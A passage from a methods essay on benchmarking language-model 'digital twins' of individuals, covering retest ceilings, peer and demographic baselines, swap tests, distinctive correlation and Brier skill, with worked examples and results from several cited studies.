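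For a yes/no case, the best possible accuracy follows from self-agreement. Let *p* be the probability of the likelier answer and *a* the self-agreement. Then *a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

With *a* = 0.85, the best possible accuracy is 91.8% if the person is equally unsure about every case. But a retest usually gives only the average of *a* over many cases, and the limit depends on how the inconsistency is spread. If the person is certain about 70% of cases and tosses a coin on the other 30%, average self-agreement is still 85%, but the best predictor also scores only 85%, because it can expect to get only half of the coin tosses right. All other patterns with this average give a limit between 85% and 91.8%, because the curve that links *p* to *a* bends downwards and any variation in *a* between cases lowers the average *p*.

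Measuring self-consistency separately on easy and hard cases narrows the range. Suppose the officer repeats 97% of decisions on the easier 70% of claims and 57% on the rest. The average is again 85%, but applying the formula to each group and averaging the results lowers the upper limit to 89.5%.

For questions with more than two options, the upper limit is simpler. The square of the largest *p*ₖ is one of the terms in *a*, so the largest *p*ₖ can't exceed √*a*. In Park and colleagues' survey, *a* was 79.5%, so the best possible accuracy is between 79.5% and 89.2%.

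The difference affects how to read their strongest results. On yes/no questions, their fine-tuned model scored 86.1% and participants repeated 88.4% of their answers, so its normalised accuracy is 97%. The actual limit is between 88.4% and 93.8%, which leaves 2 to 8 points to gain. On questions with unordered categories, the model scored 85.7% and participants repeated 86.0% of their answers. Its normalised accuracy is therefore nearly 100%, but the limit could be as high as 92.7%, which would leave 7 points to gain.

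All of this assumes that the two answers are independent and that the person hasn't changed between them. Remembering the first answer raises self-agreement and makes the limit look too high, while a lasting change in the person makes it look too low.

### The same limit for correlations

There is a similar limit on how well a model can predict numerical decisions such as prison sentences. Suppose each sentence is the sum of a stable part and noise that is independent each time. Reliability is the share of the variance in sentences that comes from the stable part, and it equals the correlation between two rounds of sentences for the same cases. A model that predicted the stable part perfectly would correlate with a single round at the square root of reliability. For the pathologists with a retest correlation of 0.63, that limit is 0.79. As with accuracy, the best model can score higher than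 the person's own second attempt, because the second attempt contains noise and the model's predictions don't.

Spearman's correction uses this to estimate how closely the model would match the person if neither were noisy:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(person's reliability × model's reliability)

Park and colleagues applied this correction to survey questions with ordered answers, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The observed correlation between models and participants was 0.64, the participants' retest correlation was 0.76, and the correlation between two runs of the models was 0.98. The corrected correlation is 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.74.

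This 0.74 isn't directly comparable with the retest figure of 0.76, because only the 0.74 has had noise removed. Their closeness therefore doesn't mean that the models are almost as good as the people. The fair comparisons are 0.74 with a perfect 1, or 0.64 with the limit of √0.76, which is 0.87. On either comparison, the models fall about a quarter short of the maximum.

The correction helps show whether people's inconsistency explains a poor result. In Park and colleagues' games played for money, the interview-based models' choices had a correlation of only 0.11 with participants' choices within each game. The participants weren't very consistent, with a retest correlation of 0.44, but the correction raises the models' figure only to 0.19. The participants' inconsistency therefore explains little of the low correlation.

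Several things can make the corrected figure misleading:

- An estimate of reliability that is too low makes the corrected correlation too high, sometimes above 1. This happens if the retest comes so late that the person has changed, or if the repeats are harder than the model's test cases.
- When reliability is low, the correction magnifies chance errors along with the real correlation. At a reliability of 0.44, it increases both by half.
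- The formula assumes that the model's errors have nothing to do with the person's noise. Park and colleagues' participants gave the interview just before they first answered the survey, so a passing mood could have coloured both. Their check against the answers from two weeks later is reassuring, because the ranking of the methods stayed the same.
- Correcting for the model's own unreliability describes an average over many runs. If an insurer will run the model once per claim, the correction should cover only the person's side.

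A retest correlation can also be high for reasons unrelated to the individual. When Park and colleagues correlated each participant's five game choices with the same participant's choices two weeks later, the average was 0.90, mostly because nearly everyone gives more in some games than in others. When they compared participants with one another within each game, the average was the 0.44 reported above. Similarly, if a judge sentenced the same set of very different crimes twice, the two rounds would correlate strongly even if the judge's differences from colleagues were random. To measure how stable the judge's own pattern is, the tester has to subtract the colleagues' average sentence for each crime from both rounds before correlating them.

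### How many repeats a retest needs

Repeating cases takes up a professional's time, so testers are tempted to repeat only a few. If an officer reconsiders 60 claims and gives the same answer on 51 (85%), the 95% confidence interval for the officer's consistency is about 74% to 92%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the simple margin-of-error formula.

That uncertainty affects everything calculated from the benchmark. A model with 80% accuracy would have a normalised accuracy of 87% if the officer's true self-consistency were 92%, and 108% if it were 74%. For yes/no decisions, the best possible accuracy could be from 74% to 96%. Even if we knew the model's accuracy exactly, we couldn't tell from the retest whether it was close to the best possible accuracy or well below it.

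Around 200 repeats would reduce the margin to 5 points, and about 540 would reduce it to 3. At ten minutes per claim, 200 repeats would take more than 33 hours. Differences between individuals are also hard to establish. The most consistent of the four radiologists gave the same reading twice for 83% of scans and the least consistent for 68%, but with 65 scans each, their intervals (72% to 90% and 56% to 78%) overlap.

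Pooling data from the person's colleagues gives a more precise average. With 25 repeats each, Ulery et al. could describe fingerprint examiners as a group quite well, but an individual examiner who repeated 22 of 25 decisions could have a true rate anywhere between 70% and 96%. The group's average may also be wrong for the target person. In Park et al.'s survey, the people whom the models predicted least accurately, such as those who hadn't finished high school, also changed their own answers most over two weeks. A model of such a person would look worse than it is if it were judged against everyone's average consistency.

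With only a few dozen repeats, the tester can reasonably combine the person's own rate with the colleagues' average, giving the person's rate more weight as the number of repeats grows. The tester should then compare the model's score with the whole interval around that estimate, not just the estimate itself, because so few repeats leave it uncertain.

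## Ruling out a copy of the average person

Retesting the person gives the upper reference point for a model's score. Several baselines can serve as the lower reference point, and each guards against a different way of scoring well without modelling the individual.

### Six baselines

| Baseline | What it predicts | What a person model may be doing if it scores no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | A random option | Nothing useful |
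| Most common answer | What most peers decide on that case | Repeating the profession's usual decision |
| Generic model | The AI system's answer with no information about the person | Giving the AI system's default answer |
| Demographics | The AI system's answer given a few facts such as age, sex and political party | Applying a stereotype of the person's group |
| Model trained on colleagues | The answer a model learns to expect from many colleagues' decisions | Using the available information less well than ordinary statistics would |
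| Simple model of the same person | The answer a basic statistical model expects from that person's past decisions | Missing habits that are plain from the record |

The baselines usually get stronger from top to bottom. However, a generic model with a mistaken idea of the profession can score lower than always giving the most common answer, so the peer baseline is still needed even when the generic model has been beaten.

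The right peer baseline depends on how the test scores predictions. If only exact matches count, the best single prediction for everybody is the most common answer. If the score is the average distance from the person's answer, the best single prediction is the median, and for squared distance it is the mean. In the games played for money in the study by Park and colleagues, predicting the average choice in each game was off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two fine-tuned models were off by only 0.24 and 0.25, but this is weak evidence that they benefited from knowing the participants, because both gave nearly everyone the same answer. A uniform answer can beat the average here because the score is based on distance, which makes the median the best uniform answer. Against the median, the models' lead would probably have shrunk or disappeared.

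The tester also has to leave the target person out when working out what peers decide. Suppose three people each toss a coin on every yes/no case. The majority of the three matches any one of them 75% of the time, because that person is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with them. A single colleague would match that person only 50% of the time. Including the target's own vote therefore makes the peer baseline look much stronger than it is when there are only three or five colleagues, though it hardly matters among a thousand survey respondents.

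For a claims officer, the equivalent of a demographic baseline is a model prompted with only the officer's rank, branch and years of service. If a model built from five years of the officer's decisions does no better than this baseline, it may have learned only how senior officers in that branch tend to decide.

A model trained on colleagues' decisions is most useful when only one person has decided each case, because it can use their decisions in similar cases to estimate what they would have decided. Such a model can also use information about the target person. Park et al. trained boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict each survey answer from a participant's demographics and other survey answers. The trees were trained on other participants who had answered the question, and were right 72.6% of the time. A language model given the participant's interview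 and survey answers, but nobody's answer to the question, scored 72.8%, hardly any better than the trees.

Training a model on other people's data can also show how much personal material helps. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same open-weight language model twice on other participants' answers. The version given only demographics scored 62.2% on new participants, and the version given their interviews and survey answers scored 75.2%. Both versions had learned how the population answers, so the 13-point difference comes from the richer personal material.

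### The share of the gap closed

The share of the gap closed puts the peer baseline at zero and self-consistency at 100%:

share of the gap closed = (model's accuracy − peer baseline) / (self-consistency − peer baseline)

In Park and colleagues' survey, the gap is 79.5 − 59.3, or 20.2 points. The table applies both measures to their results.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
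|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | Below zero |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Language model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Language model with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Boosted trees | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Language model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
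| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic model is much further from a copy of the person than its normalised accuracy of 76% suggests. It closes only 5% of the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the person's own consistency. The model with interview and survey answers closes two thirds of that gap, which is good evidence that it has learned about individuals.

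The difference is starker in the money games. The same richly informed model was off by 0.29 on average, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Subtracting each error from 1 gives scores of 0.71 and 0.79, and so a normalised accuracy of 90%. But predicting the average choice for everyone was off by only 0.28, so the model did slightly worse than a copy of the average person.

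The share of the gap closed can overstate a model's performance because self-consistency isn't a ceiling on accuracy. The best possible accuracy in this survey could be as high as 89.2%, so the model that closed 67% of the gap may have covered as little as 45% of the distance that the best possible predictor could.

A narrow gap also makes the measure unstable. For the officer who agrees with most colleagues on 88 cases in 100 and repeats 93 decisions in 100, a model with 90% accuracy closes 40% of the gap. With 200 test decisions, that accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the share of the gap closed could be anything from −40% to 120%, even if the other two figures were exact. Testers should therefore report the model's lead in percentage points as well as the share.

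The lower reference point also has to be clear. Park and colleagues report that interviews and survey answers together closed a median of 53.5% of a gap. That figure can't be compared with the 67% above, because their gap starts from the demographic model and concerns distortions across the whole sample, such as too little variation between people.

### Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study

Researchers at Columbia University tested person models twice on the same people, first without most of these baselines and then with several of them. Toubia and colleagues created the Twin-2K-500 data set from the 500 questions that each participant answered in the retest study described earlier. They gave a language model each participant's answers to all but the 88 repeated questions, most of which came from classic experiments on biases in judgement and the rest from a study of prices. The person models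 were 71.7% accurate on these 88 questions, and the participants' self-consistency was 81.7%, so normalised accuracy was about 88%. But random answers were 59.2% accurate, which is a normalised accuracy of 72%.

The models' mistakes suggest that they often gave the language model's own answer. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the person models gave the right number, compared with about 10% of the participants. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine against it that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their models did. Here the models failed to copy even the average person. A person model can therefore err towards what most people answer or towards what the language model would answer by default, and a test needs both a peer baseline and a generic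 model to tell these errors apart.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same participants back for 19 new studies. In total, 1,784 people took part, and the team registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation |
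|---|---|---|
| (Random answers, no language model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The person models beat random answers by 11.9 points, but the generic model already beat them by 10.5. The advantage over demographics, 0.2 points, could easily be chance. The correlations are more favourable to the full set of answers because they measure whether a model ranks people correctly, which it can do while missing their exact answers. Even so, 0.20 is weak. (The generic model's correlation isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.)

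This comparison doesn't include the average human answer, which might have been a hard baseline to beat. Accuracy here measures how close a prediction is to the person's actual answer. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, always predicting the midpoint would give an average error of a quarter of the scale, and a score of 75%. Real answers aren't spread evenly, but the example shows that it's possible to score near 75% without knowing anything about the people being predicted.

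An earlier version of the paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, gives the same accuracies as the latest manuscript for the person models and for random answers. The published abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, gives the same average correlation as the latest manuscript. The latest manuscript adds cognitive tasks and questions about technology to the earlier version's list of areas where the models did best.

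Peng and colleagues also tested whether the language model or the personal material was limiting the results. Replacing GPT-4.1 with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve the results overall. They then trained boosted trees on the answers that other participants gave to each new question. Even with 650 people in the training data and all 500 answers about each person, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29. The person models matched the correlation of trees trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of trees trained on about 75.

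The trees were also little more accurate with the full set of answers than with demographics alone. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the answers themselves. Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and attitudes to money may not help much in predicting whether someone would share a particular news article.

### Closer to the person or to a stereotype?

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the person models distorted the people they were meant to reproduce:

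- **Insufficient individuation.** The models' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average distance between a person model and the generic model was 0.175 of the scale, but between a person model and its target person it was 0.252.
- **Stereotyping.** The person models were closer still to models that had only demographics, at a distance of 0.132. The news release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* compares this to answering as an average woman instead of an individual one.
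- **Representation bias.** The models were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and religious habits.
- **Ideological bias.** The models trusted both other people and technology more than the participants did. For example, they were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- **Hyper-rationality.** The models knew more and reasoned better than the participants. In a new experiment they failed to show the human tendency to stay with a default option, but they showed it strongly in a classic experiment that their training text probably described.

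The first two distortions suggest a copy of a typical answer, but neither comparison is conclusive. Cronbach's algebra implies that low variation isn't necessarily a fault in a predictor with poor information. The distances also don't allow for noise in people's answers. Suppose an officer's usual decision differs from the generic model's on 10% of cases, and noise reverses a random 12% of the officer's decisions. A perfect model of the officer's usual decisions would agree with the generic model on 90% of cases but with the officer on only 88%, so it would look like a copy of the generic model.

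Park and colleagues ran similar tests on 200 of their participants. Models given only demographics matched the generic model's answers 75% of the time and the person's answers 61% of the time. Those given interviews and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. It depends only on questions where the person and the generic model give different answers, because on the rest a person model matches both or neither. Across all questions, the demographic models matched the generic model more often than the person, by 14 points, while the richly informed models matched the person more often, by 10 points.

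Park and colleagues' test for stereotyping gave a narrower result. They compared each model's answers with those of a model given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Models built from a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves gave answers closer to this stereotype's than to the person's, by 15.6 points. Models built from interviews and survey answers were closer to the person, but only by 3.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.1).

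These results conflict less with the mega-study than they seem to. Peng and colleagues' models in the mega-study also had plenty of personal material, so the amount can't fully explain the difference. But Park and colleagues asked about religion, family, politics and work, which the interviews and other survey questions cover directly, while the mega-study asked about new situations that had little to do with participants' earlier answers. The money games in Park and colleagues' study also had little to do with the interviews, and personal material didn't help there either. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and the mega-study mainly used GPT-4.1, so a newer model might do better in the mega-study. For now, the evidence supports individual prediction mainly where the personal material is closely related to what is being tested.

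*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) offers another way to separate a model's knowledge of a person from its knowledge of the average person. On the Twin-2K-500 tasks, its person models scored between 67.8% and 72.0%, depending on the language model, but most correlations between predicted and real answers across people on a single item were below 0.30. Zhang and Ma also had person models fill in a personality questionnaire, then corrected the models' answers to each question using the average of some participants' real answers. This removed most of the difference between the models' average trait scores and people's, but barely changed how well the models distinguished one person from another on a question. This is expected, because moving everyone's predicted answer by the same amount can't change who scores higher than whom.

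Zhang and Ma then combined the question averages with the person models' original answers. The resulting trait scores were closer to the real ones than scores from question averages alone, so the person models contributed something. Adding demographics did not consistently improve the scores further. A tester can do the same for a claims officer by predicting held-out decisions from the peer average alone, and then from the peer average and the person model together. The improvement is the person model's contribution beyond the peer average.

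### The swap test

The swap test compares a person model with models built from just as much information about somebody else, whereas the baselines so far use less information. In the invented example below, a tester builds models of two claims officers and has each model predict both officers' held-out decisions.

| | Officer A's decisions | Officer B's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model of officer A | 86% | 90% |
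| Model of officer B | 82% | 86% |

The model of officer A predicts A four points better than the model of B does, but it also predicts B four points better than B's own model does. Its advantage may come from a longer record, which would have taught it more about the job in general. Officer B is also easier for both models to predict. We can account for both differences by comparing the average accuracy when model and officer match with the average when they don't. Both averages are 86%, so there is no evidence that either model captures anything specific to its own officer. If the mismatched average had been 82%, neither a longer record nor an easier officer could have explained the four-point gap.

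Part of this test appears in He and colleagues' work on PersonaJudge, their system for modelling individual annotators. They drew each annotator's examples from a pool of 40 judgements and tested the model on another 60. They then swapped in other annotators' examples, keeping the language model and the type and number of examples the same. On harmlessness, accuracy was 47.7% with the right annotator's examples and 45.0% with other annotators' examples. On helpfulness, it was 51.5% and 47.1%. The differences of 2.8 and 4.4 points are small but statistically significant.

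The swap also helps because a comparison with the generic model can make the personal part look too small or too large. On helpfulness, PersonaJudge was only 1.4 points better than the same language models with no examples. But other annotators' examples gave lower accuracy than no examples (47.1% against 49.6%, on slightly different sets of items). Examples from the wrong person seem to have lowered accuracy, and the right person's examples had to make up for that loss before they could show a gain. In the business-idea study described earlier, other experts' scores had the opposite effect and usually helped.

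Passing a swap test doesn't mean the model has learned much. PersonaJudge didn't significantly beat a baseline that always gives each annotator's most frequent answer. It was 1.9 points behind on harmlessness and 4.2 points ahead on helpfulness, and both differences could be chance. This may be partly because He and colleagues deliberately balanced the examples between neutral answers and preferences, so the prompt didn't show how often the annotator stayed neutral. That habit is quite stable. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, the rates of neutral answers on the two tasks correlated at 0.73.

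The choice of swap partner also matters. A model that has learned only that a judge's sentences are six months longer than average will predict that judge better than a lenient colleague's model will. A swap with that colleague shows that the model has learned the judge's general severity, but not that it has learned which crimes the judge treats differently. To test for that, the tester should swap with the colleague whose severity is closest to the judge's.

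### A simple model of the same person

The most demanding baseline is often a simple one built from the same record as the person model. It can be the person's most frequent answer, as in He and colleagues' comparison, the average answer of the person's colleagues shifted by how much harsher or more lenient the person generally is, or a small statistical model fitted to the person's past decisions. If the person model can't beat these, the record contains useful information about the person that the model isn't using.

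In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, respondents decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Eight language models then predicted each respondent's last 20 decisions, first with no examples and then with that respondent's first 20 decisions in the prompt. Where respondents had to choose one of the patients, the models' average accuracy was 58.6% without the examples and 58.4% with them. Four models improved and four got worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 58.5% to 64.2%.

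A decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 76.6% of the time, and a small neural network 82.4%. When respondents could also decline to choose, the two scored 71.1% and 76.1%, and no language model scored above 54.5%. The language models therefore made little or no use of the information in the 20 decisions, and having too few examples doesn't explain their results. Kidney cases do suit the statistical models, because each case consists of a few well-defined facts about each patient, whereas a claims file or a court case is mostly text. The language models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn more from the same examples.

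Part of the tree's 76.6% accuracy also comes from preferences that respondents share. If most respondents prefer to give the kidney to a younger patient or a lighter drinker, a tree fitted to one respondent's decisions learns that preference along with anything peculiar to the respondent. Each respondent saw different random cases, which makes it hard to calculate what most people would have chosen, but a swap test is still possible. Using each tree to predict the other respondents' decisions would show how much of its accuracy depends on having the right person's decisions.

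## Choosing scores and reading them together

A model can beat a baseline on one score and lose to it on another, because each score is sensitive to different errors. The table lists seven scores useful for person models.

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | How often the model gives the person's exact decision | How far off the wrong predictions are |
| Mean absolute error | The average distance between prediction and decision | Whether the model can tell people or cases apart |
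| Correlation across people | Whether the model ranks people correctly on one case | Whether its predictions are too high, too low or too similar |
| Correlation across cases | Whether the model ranks one person's cases correctly | Whether everyone in the job would rank them that way |
| Distinctive correlation | Whether the model deviates from the peer average on the same cases and in the same direction as the person | The person's general severity, and the size of the deviations |
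| Ratio of spreads | How much the model's answers vary compared with people's | Whether the variation belongs to the right people |
| Brier skill against the peer distribution | How much the model's probabilities improve on the shares of peers who chose each option | Whether a low score comes from overconfidence or from a lack of information |

### Exact match and mean absolute error

Exact match suits decisions with a few distinct options, such as paying or refusing a claim. It is too strict for prison sentences, because a prediction of 23 months for a sentence of 24 scores the same as a prediction of 60. Mean absolute error gives credit for near misses. Researchers often convert it into an accuracy score by dividing it by the width of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. Peng and colleagues did this in their mega-study, so a prediction of 6 for an answer of 5 on a scale from 1 to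 7 scored 0.833.

A wide scale can make this score almost meaningless. If a policy covers losses up to £1 million but nearly all claims are under £20,000, a model that predicts £10,000 every time scores about 99%. It is better to report the error in pounds, next to the peer baseline's error.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) adds that baseline to the Twin-2K-500 results. The person models are slightly less accurate than the baseline, which predicts each question's average answer for everyone. On the original tasks, the baseline scores 75.6%, the person models 72.7% and the participants' own retest 81.6%. Normalised accuracy is therefore 89% for the models and 93% for the baseline. In the mega-study, the baseline scores 76.5% and the models 75.7% when every answer counts equally.

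### How correlation can rise while accuracy barely moves

The same person models did contain some information about individuals, which accuracy largely failed to register. One of the mega-study's outcomes was how strongly participants felt a lack of control. Models given only demographics had an accuracy of 0.892 on it and a correlation across people of 0.105. With all the personal material, accuracy rose only to 0.907, but the correlation rose to 0.555. (Peng and colleagues chose this outcome because the contrast is unusually sharp.)

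The paper's example is two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. The demographic models might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. The fuller models might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order.

Errors also shrink slowly as correlation rises. If a model's predictions have the best possible level and spread, its typical error (the root-mean-square error) is

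typical error = standard deviation of people's answers × √(1 − *r*²)

The expected error is 99% of the standard deviation at *r* = 0.105 and 83% at *r* = 0.555, which is about a sixth lower. The observed error fell by 14%, from 0.108 of the scale to 0.093, so the small rise in accuracy is roughly what a correlation of 0.555 should produce. The rise looks negligible because any plausible answer gets most of a score of 0.9.

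### Correlation across people and across cases

Two studies can both report a "correlation with human answers" but measure different things. Psychologists who study how well people judge each other distinguish two kinds of accuracy. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* defines trait accuracy as telling whether one person is more agreeable than another, and profile accuracy as telling whether a given person is more agreeable than extraverted. Trait accuracy is a correlation across people, and profile accuracy is a correlation across items for one person.

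For the games played for money, Park and colleagues report both correlations. The middle column shows the correlation between each person's five choices and the model's five choices. The right-hand column shows the correlation across all participants within each game, averaged over the games.

| What the model knew | Across games, for one person | Across people, within one game |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.56 | 0.04 |
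| A paragraph by the participant | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Survey answers | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Interview | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| (The participants, two weeks later) | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The models rank in nearly opposite orders in the two columns. Predicting which games draw large amounts from almost everybody is enough for a correlation of 0.56, and the models given the least personal material did this best. They could barely predict who would give more than others. The models given interviews did slightly better at that, but a correlation of 0.11 is too weak to be of much use.

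A correlation across people requires models of many people, so a tester with a model of only one professional can calculate only the correlation across cases. This is the easier of the two to inflate. A few extreme cases can also dominate it, such as one very large claim among many small ones. For this reason, *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, which classifies 43 measures, recommends rank-based correlations.

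### Distinctive correlation

Suppose a person rates five cases, and a model predicts the ratings. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Peer average | Person | Model | Person's deviation | Model's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 11 | +2 | +1 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 21 | −2 | +1 |
| C | 30 | 33 | 31 | +3 | +1 |
| D | 40 | 37 | 40 | −3 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 55 | 50 | +5 | 0 |

The model's ratings correlate with the person's at 0.98, but so do the peer averages. The distinctive correlation uses only the deviations in the last two columns, which average +1 for the person and +0.6 for the model. Subtracting these averages and multiplying the two results for each case gives 0.4, −1.2, 0.8, 2.4 and −2.4. These products add up to zero, so the distinctive correlation is 0, which means the model's deviations don't predict which cases this person treats differently.

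The model's mean absolute error is nevertheless 2.8, compared with 3.0 for the peer averages. It does a little better because its ratings, like the person's, are slightly above the peer average overall. The model therefore reproduces a little of the person's general severity, which a distinctive correlation does not measure, so the tester should report the average deviation separately.

A second model that answered 11, 19, 31, 39 and 52 would capture the person's pattern almost perfectly. Its raw correlation would be 0.99, barely higher than the first model's, but its distinctive correlation would also be 0.99.

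The method comes from research on personality profiles. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, brought together similarity, normativeness (resemblance to the average profile) and distinctiveness. According to Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, people generally show less distinctive accuracy than normative accuracy. A person model's distinctive correlation will probably also be far below its raw correlation, and that alone doesn't mean the model has failed.

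The result depends on which peers' average is subtracted. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, subtracted separate averages for men and women because the typical profile can differ between them. Likewise, if one branch of an insurer is strict about storm claims, a tester who subtracts the whole company's average will credit the model with matching an individual officer even if it has reproduced only the strictness common to the branch.

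Averaging over only a few colleagues can also make the person's and the model's deviations correlate when the model has learned nothing about the person. If the three colleagues who rated a case happened to be harsh on it, subtracting their average lowers both deviations together. Suppose each of *k* colleagues deviates from the profession's true average independently, and by as much as the target person does. A model that predicts exactly the true average will then have an expected distinctive correlation of about 1/√(*k* + 1), which is 0.5 with three colleagues and 0.22 with twenty. The remedy is to split the colleagues into two groups at random, then subtract one group's average from the person's decisions and the other group's average from the model's.

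### Level and spread

Correlation doesn't depend on the level or spread of a model's predictions, so two models with the same correlation can differ in error. In Park and colleagues' study, interview-based and survey-based models matched the pattern of a person's five personality traits about equally well, with correlations across traits of 0.83 and 0.82. But the average error was 0.57 points for the interview-based models and 0.49 for the survey-based ones. The interview-based models misjudged the overall level of a person's scores more, and typically overstated the gap between the person's high and low traits by about 10%.

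This kind of error is fairly easy to repair. A tester can set aside some of the person's decisions, then shift and stretch the model's predictions to fit them. But a model with the wrong pattern needs better information about the person.

The ratio of spreads is usually the standard deviation of the models' answers across people, divided by that of the people's own answers. In Park and colleagues' survey, it was 0.70 for models given demographics and 0.87 for models given interviews and survey answers. It was 0.85 for their boosted trees, which are not language models, so a ratio somewhat below 1 does not indicate a fault specific to language models.

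For predicting individuals, a ratio of 1 is usually too high. Let *s* be the ratio of spreads and *r* the correlation across people, and suppose the model gets the average answer right. Its squared error, as a multiple of the squared error from giving everyone the average answer, is

relative squared error = 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

The relative error is lowest when *s* equals *r*, which is Cronbach's result in another form. At *r* = 0.4, the relative error is 0.84 for a model with *s* = 0.4 and 1.2 for a model with *s* = 1. The second model's answers are as varied as people's, but its error in predicting individuals is 20% higher than if it had predicted the average answer for everyone. Aiming for *s* = 1 makes sense only when the purpose is to imitate a whole group.

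### Brier skill against the peer distribution

A model may have learned that an officer is stricter than most but still give payment a higher probability than refusal on every claim. Its best guess is then always to pay, so its exact-match score doesn't reflect what it has learned about the officer. Asking the model for probabilities makes it possible to score this.

For a yes/no decision, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of "yes" and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. (With more options, the squared differences are added up over the options.) Brier skill compares this with a reference forecast:

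Brier skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

The reference for a person model should be the peer distribution, the share of colleagues who chose each option on that case. Suppose 30% of colleagues would refuse each of ten claims, and the officer refuses three and pays seven. The peer forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49 on each refusal and 0.09 on each payment, for a Brier score of 0.21. A model that gives the three refused claims a 40% chance of refusal and the other seven a 20% chance has a Brier score of 0.136, so its skill is 1 − 0.136/0.21, or 0.35. On exact match, both the model and the peers' majority score 70%.

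Park and colleagues asked their models of 200 participants for probabilities. Brier skill, measured against the sample's own distribution of answers, was 0.03 for models given demographics, 0.21 for those given interviews and 0.28 for those given interviews and survey answers. All three were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model captures the individual. A forecast that repeats the sample's distribution is also well calibrated, but its skill is 0. A skill of 1 is not a realistic target, because no forecast can predict the noise in a person's decisions.

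### Reading the scores for one assessor

In an invented example, a claims assessor paid or refused each of 200 held-out claims. The majority decision of her colleagues matches hers on 150 of them, and the model's decision matches hers on 164.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agreed with the majority | 142 | 8 | 150 |
| She departed from the majority | 22 | 28 | 50 |
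| All claims | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The peer baseline is 75% and the model's accuracy is 82%. If her self-consistency is 85%, the model has closed (82 − 75)/(85 − 75), or 70%, of the gap.

As the rows show, that lead comes from the 30 claims on which the model contradicted the majority. On 22 of them she had contradicted it too, so the model caught 44% of her 50 departures. The other 8 were false departures, because she had agreed with the majority. A model that contradicted the majority on 30 claims at random would catch only seven or eight of her departures and make 22 or 23 false ones.

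The exact version of McNemar's test can check whether the model's lead could be luck. It leaves out the 170 claims on which the model and the majority are both right or both wrong, because these can't show which is better. On the other 30, the model is right 22 times and the majority 8 times. If the two were equally good, each of these 30 claims would be like a coin toss. The chance of 22 or more heads in 30 tosses is 0.8%, and counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it, so *p* is about 0.016.

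The model's lead is 7 points, 82% against 75%. If a tester treated the two scores as results from separate samples, the margin of error would be 8 points and the lead would be inconclusive. Pairing the predictions claim by claim reduces the margin to about 5 points, which puts the lead between 2 and 12. This is good evidence that the model beats the majority, but the share of the gap closed could still be anything from about 17% to over 100%. Linked claims, such as those from a single storm, would widen the margin.

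The 70% also depends on treating self-consistency as the limit on accuracy. With a self-consistency of 85%, the best possible accuracy could be as high as 91.8%, as shown earlier. The model would then have covered 7 of 16.8 points, or 42%, so the true figure lies between 42% and 70%.

Noise also limits how many departures a model could catch. If she is equally unsure about every claim, about 13 of her 50 departures were noise, and a perfect model of her usual decisions would catch the other 37. If she is certain about 70% of claims and tosses a coin on the rest, about 30 of the 50 were noise. Catching 44% of departures is therefore better than it sounds.

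A model can also reflect something specific to her without beating the majority. Suppose it had correctly predicted 15 of her departures from the majority and wrongly predicted 15 others. Its accuracy would be 75%, the same as the peer baseline, so the share of the gap closed would be zero. Yet it would have predicted departures on 30% of the claims where she departed and only 10% of the others. This difference may come from information about her, but it may also arise because the model predicts departures on disputed claims, where any assessor is more likely to depart from the majority. A swap test with a colleague's model can distinguish the two explanations.

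### Why matching a group says nothing about its members

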